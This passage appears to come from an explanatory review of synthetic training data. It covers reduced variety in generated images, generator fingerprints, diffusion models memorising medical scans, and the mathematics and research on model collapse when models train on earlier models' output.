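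The newer generators follow prompts more accurately and make more attractive pictures, but their pictures for any one prompt vary less. Someone who asks for a dog probably wants a good photograph of a typical one, while training a classifier also requires pictures of dogs that are badly lit, half hidden or facing away. Detailed captions recovered some of the classifiers' lost accuracy, but these captions described real photographs, which a developer short of real data would not have.

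Shapes in the generated pictures were more useful than textures. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues converted all the pictures to depth maps, which record only how far away each point is, the gap between real and generated training data narrowed. The gap was much wider for a network that could use only small patches of each picture.

That suggests replacing the generated textures, as Geirhos and colleagues did when they restyled photographs as paintings. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) combines generated images with this kind of restyling and reports better robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur. It also notes that researchers had hardly studied whether generated images help with such corruptions, so there is still little evidence.

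Generators also leave recognisable marks. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 learned to identify which generator had made a picture. It was right 98.94% of the time even on pictures from a different kind of prompt than those it trained on, and moderate blur or noise made little difference. These marks don't help a classifier tell classes apart if the same generator made the pictures for every class. But adding generated pictures only to the rare classes might create a shortcut, because the classifier could use the marks to predict a rare class.

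### Generators that copy their training images

Hospitals would like to share generated scans instead of real ones, which contain private information about patients. This protects patients only if the generator doesn't reproduce the scans it trained on.

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. If the training set contains pictures x₁, …, xₘ and z is a noisy picture with noise of size σ, the guess with the lowest average squared error is

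x̂(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp( −‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2σ² )

The best guess is an average of the training pictures that gives the most weight to those closest to the noisy picture z. Suppose there are only two training pictures, a black pixel (0) and a white pixel (1), and the noisy value is 0.6. With noise of 0.5, the best guess is 0.60. With noise of 0.1, it is above 0.999, practically a copy of the white picture. A generator that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore produce only copies. Real generators make new pictures because they fit the data imperfectly, and they are more likely to copy when they have few pictures to learn from.

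In *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis*, Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on 242 small three-dimensional images of diseased heart arteries. They generated 1,000 new images and used a separate network to find the one closest to each training image. Two people then judged whether each match was a copy. Mirrored and rotated versions counted as copies because they still show the same patient's anatomy.

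The generator had memorised 59% of the training images (about 143). When the researchers also trained it on altered copies, the share fell to 41% (about 99). They suggest this happened because the generator saw each image less often in exactly the same form. This is fairly direct evidence that augmentation can reduce copying, but 41% is still far too high to protect patients. The true figures may be higher, since generating more images could reveal more copies.

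Copying persisted with a larger training set. For a model trained on 904 knee scans, Dar and colleagues checked 150 of the closest matches and judged 33% of them to be copies.

### When each model trains on the last one's output

As generated pictures and text spread across the web, new models will train on the output of older ones. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality or variety that can follow.

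The simplest example is a model that learns only the mean and variance of a bell curve. It estimates them from n real samples and then generates n new ones. The next model trains only on those, and so on. The usual estimate of variance is slightly too small on average, because it measures how far the samples are from their own mean, and that mean lies closer to them than the true one does. Each generation keeps a share (n − 1)/n of the variance on average, so after t generations the expected variance is

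σ² × ( (n − 1)/n )ᵗ

where σ² is the variance of the real data.

| Generations | Variance left, 10 samples each | Variance left, 100 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

Correcting the variance estimate keeps the variance the same on average, but it still shrinks in a typical run, so the collapse still happens. Once the variance has fallen close to zero by chance, the model generates nearly identical samples, and later models cannot recover the lost variety.

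Text can lose rare words and facts in the same way. If one sentence in a hundred contains the name of a rare bird, a sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained on a sample without the name never generates it, and neither does any model trained on that model's output.

According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), Alemohammad and colleagues reported in 2023 that quality or variety declines when each generation of models gets too little fresh real data, a condition they named Model Autophagy Disorder. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024. They found that training indiscriminately on generated data makes the tails of the original distribution disappear, according to *Technohybridism* (2026).

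Limited samples are one cause of model collapse, but *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also lists errors from models that cannot represent the data exactly and from training that doesn't find the best fit. These errors don't necessarily make the output less varied. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), generated samples gradually spread out from the true distribution when only 10% of each round's training data was real.

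### Does keeping the real data prevent collapse?

In the bell-curve example, each model trains only on the previous model's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers are more likely to add generated data to their existing data, and that the damage then stays limited.

In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove a lower bound on the variance in this case for bell curves in any number of dimensions. If the first model trains on n real samples and later models keep all earlier data, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the true value. With ten real samples, at least 80% of the variance remains after any number of generations, even if no more real data arrives. If each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, only 0.5% would remain after 50 generations.

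*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who disagree, arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as avoiding collapse. A model may stop getting worse but never become accurate, because generated samples repeat its early errors.

Turgeman and Tirer use the stricter standard, under which the model must approach the true distribution as the generations go on. At round t, let rₜ be the share of new data that is real and wₜ the new data's share of everything collected so far. They prove that the model approaches the truth exactly when

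r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + …

grows without limit. If every round adds the same amount of data, wₜ shrinks roughly like 1/t. Any constant real share is then enough, even 1%, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so very slowly, for example like 1/log t. But a share that shrinks like 1/t^0.1 is too small, and so is a supply of real data that stops altogether. The developer doesn't have to tell real samples from generated ones.

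This need not conflict with the drift at 10% real data, because that experiment trained each round on fresh data and the current model's output and discarded data from earlier rounds. It is harder to reconcile with the review's warning that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. But the review defines collapse as worsening performance, and a model can perform worse than one trained only on real data while still approaching the truth.

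A guarantee about the long run may also be of limited use to a developer who trains only a few generations of models. Turgeman and Tirer show that the estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate if less than half of each new batch is generated. Above half, it improves more slowly, and the rate approaches zero as the generated share approaches 100%. Detecting and removing generated data could therefore still help a lot. Their experiments with an image generator trained repeatedly on CIFAR-10 fit the theory, but the proof is about bell curves, so it can't be used to determine how much real text or how many real photographs a large model needs.

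The practical risk also depends on how the generated data was made and selected. Rephrased web text is less risky than the bell curve example, because each rewrite starts from a real page and can keep its rare facts. People also choose which generated pictures and paragraphs to publish. Their choices add information the model didn't supply, but could reduce variety if everyone picks the same kind of picture.
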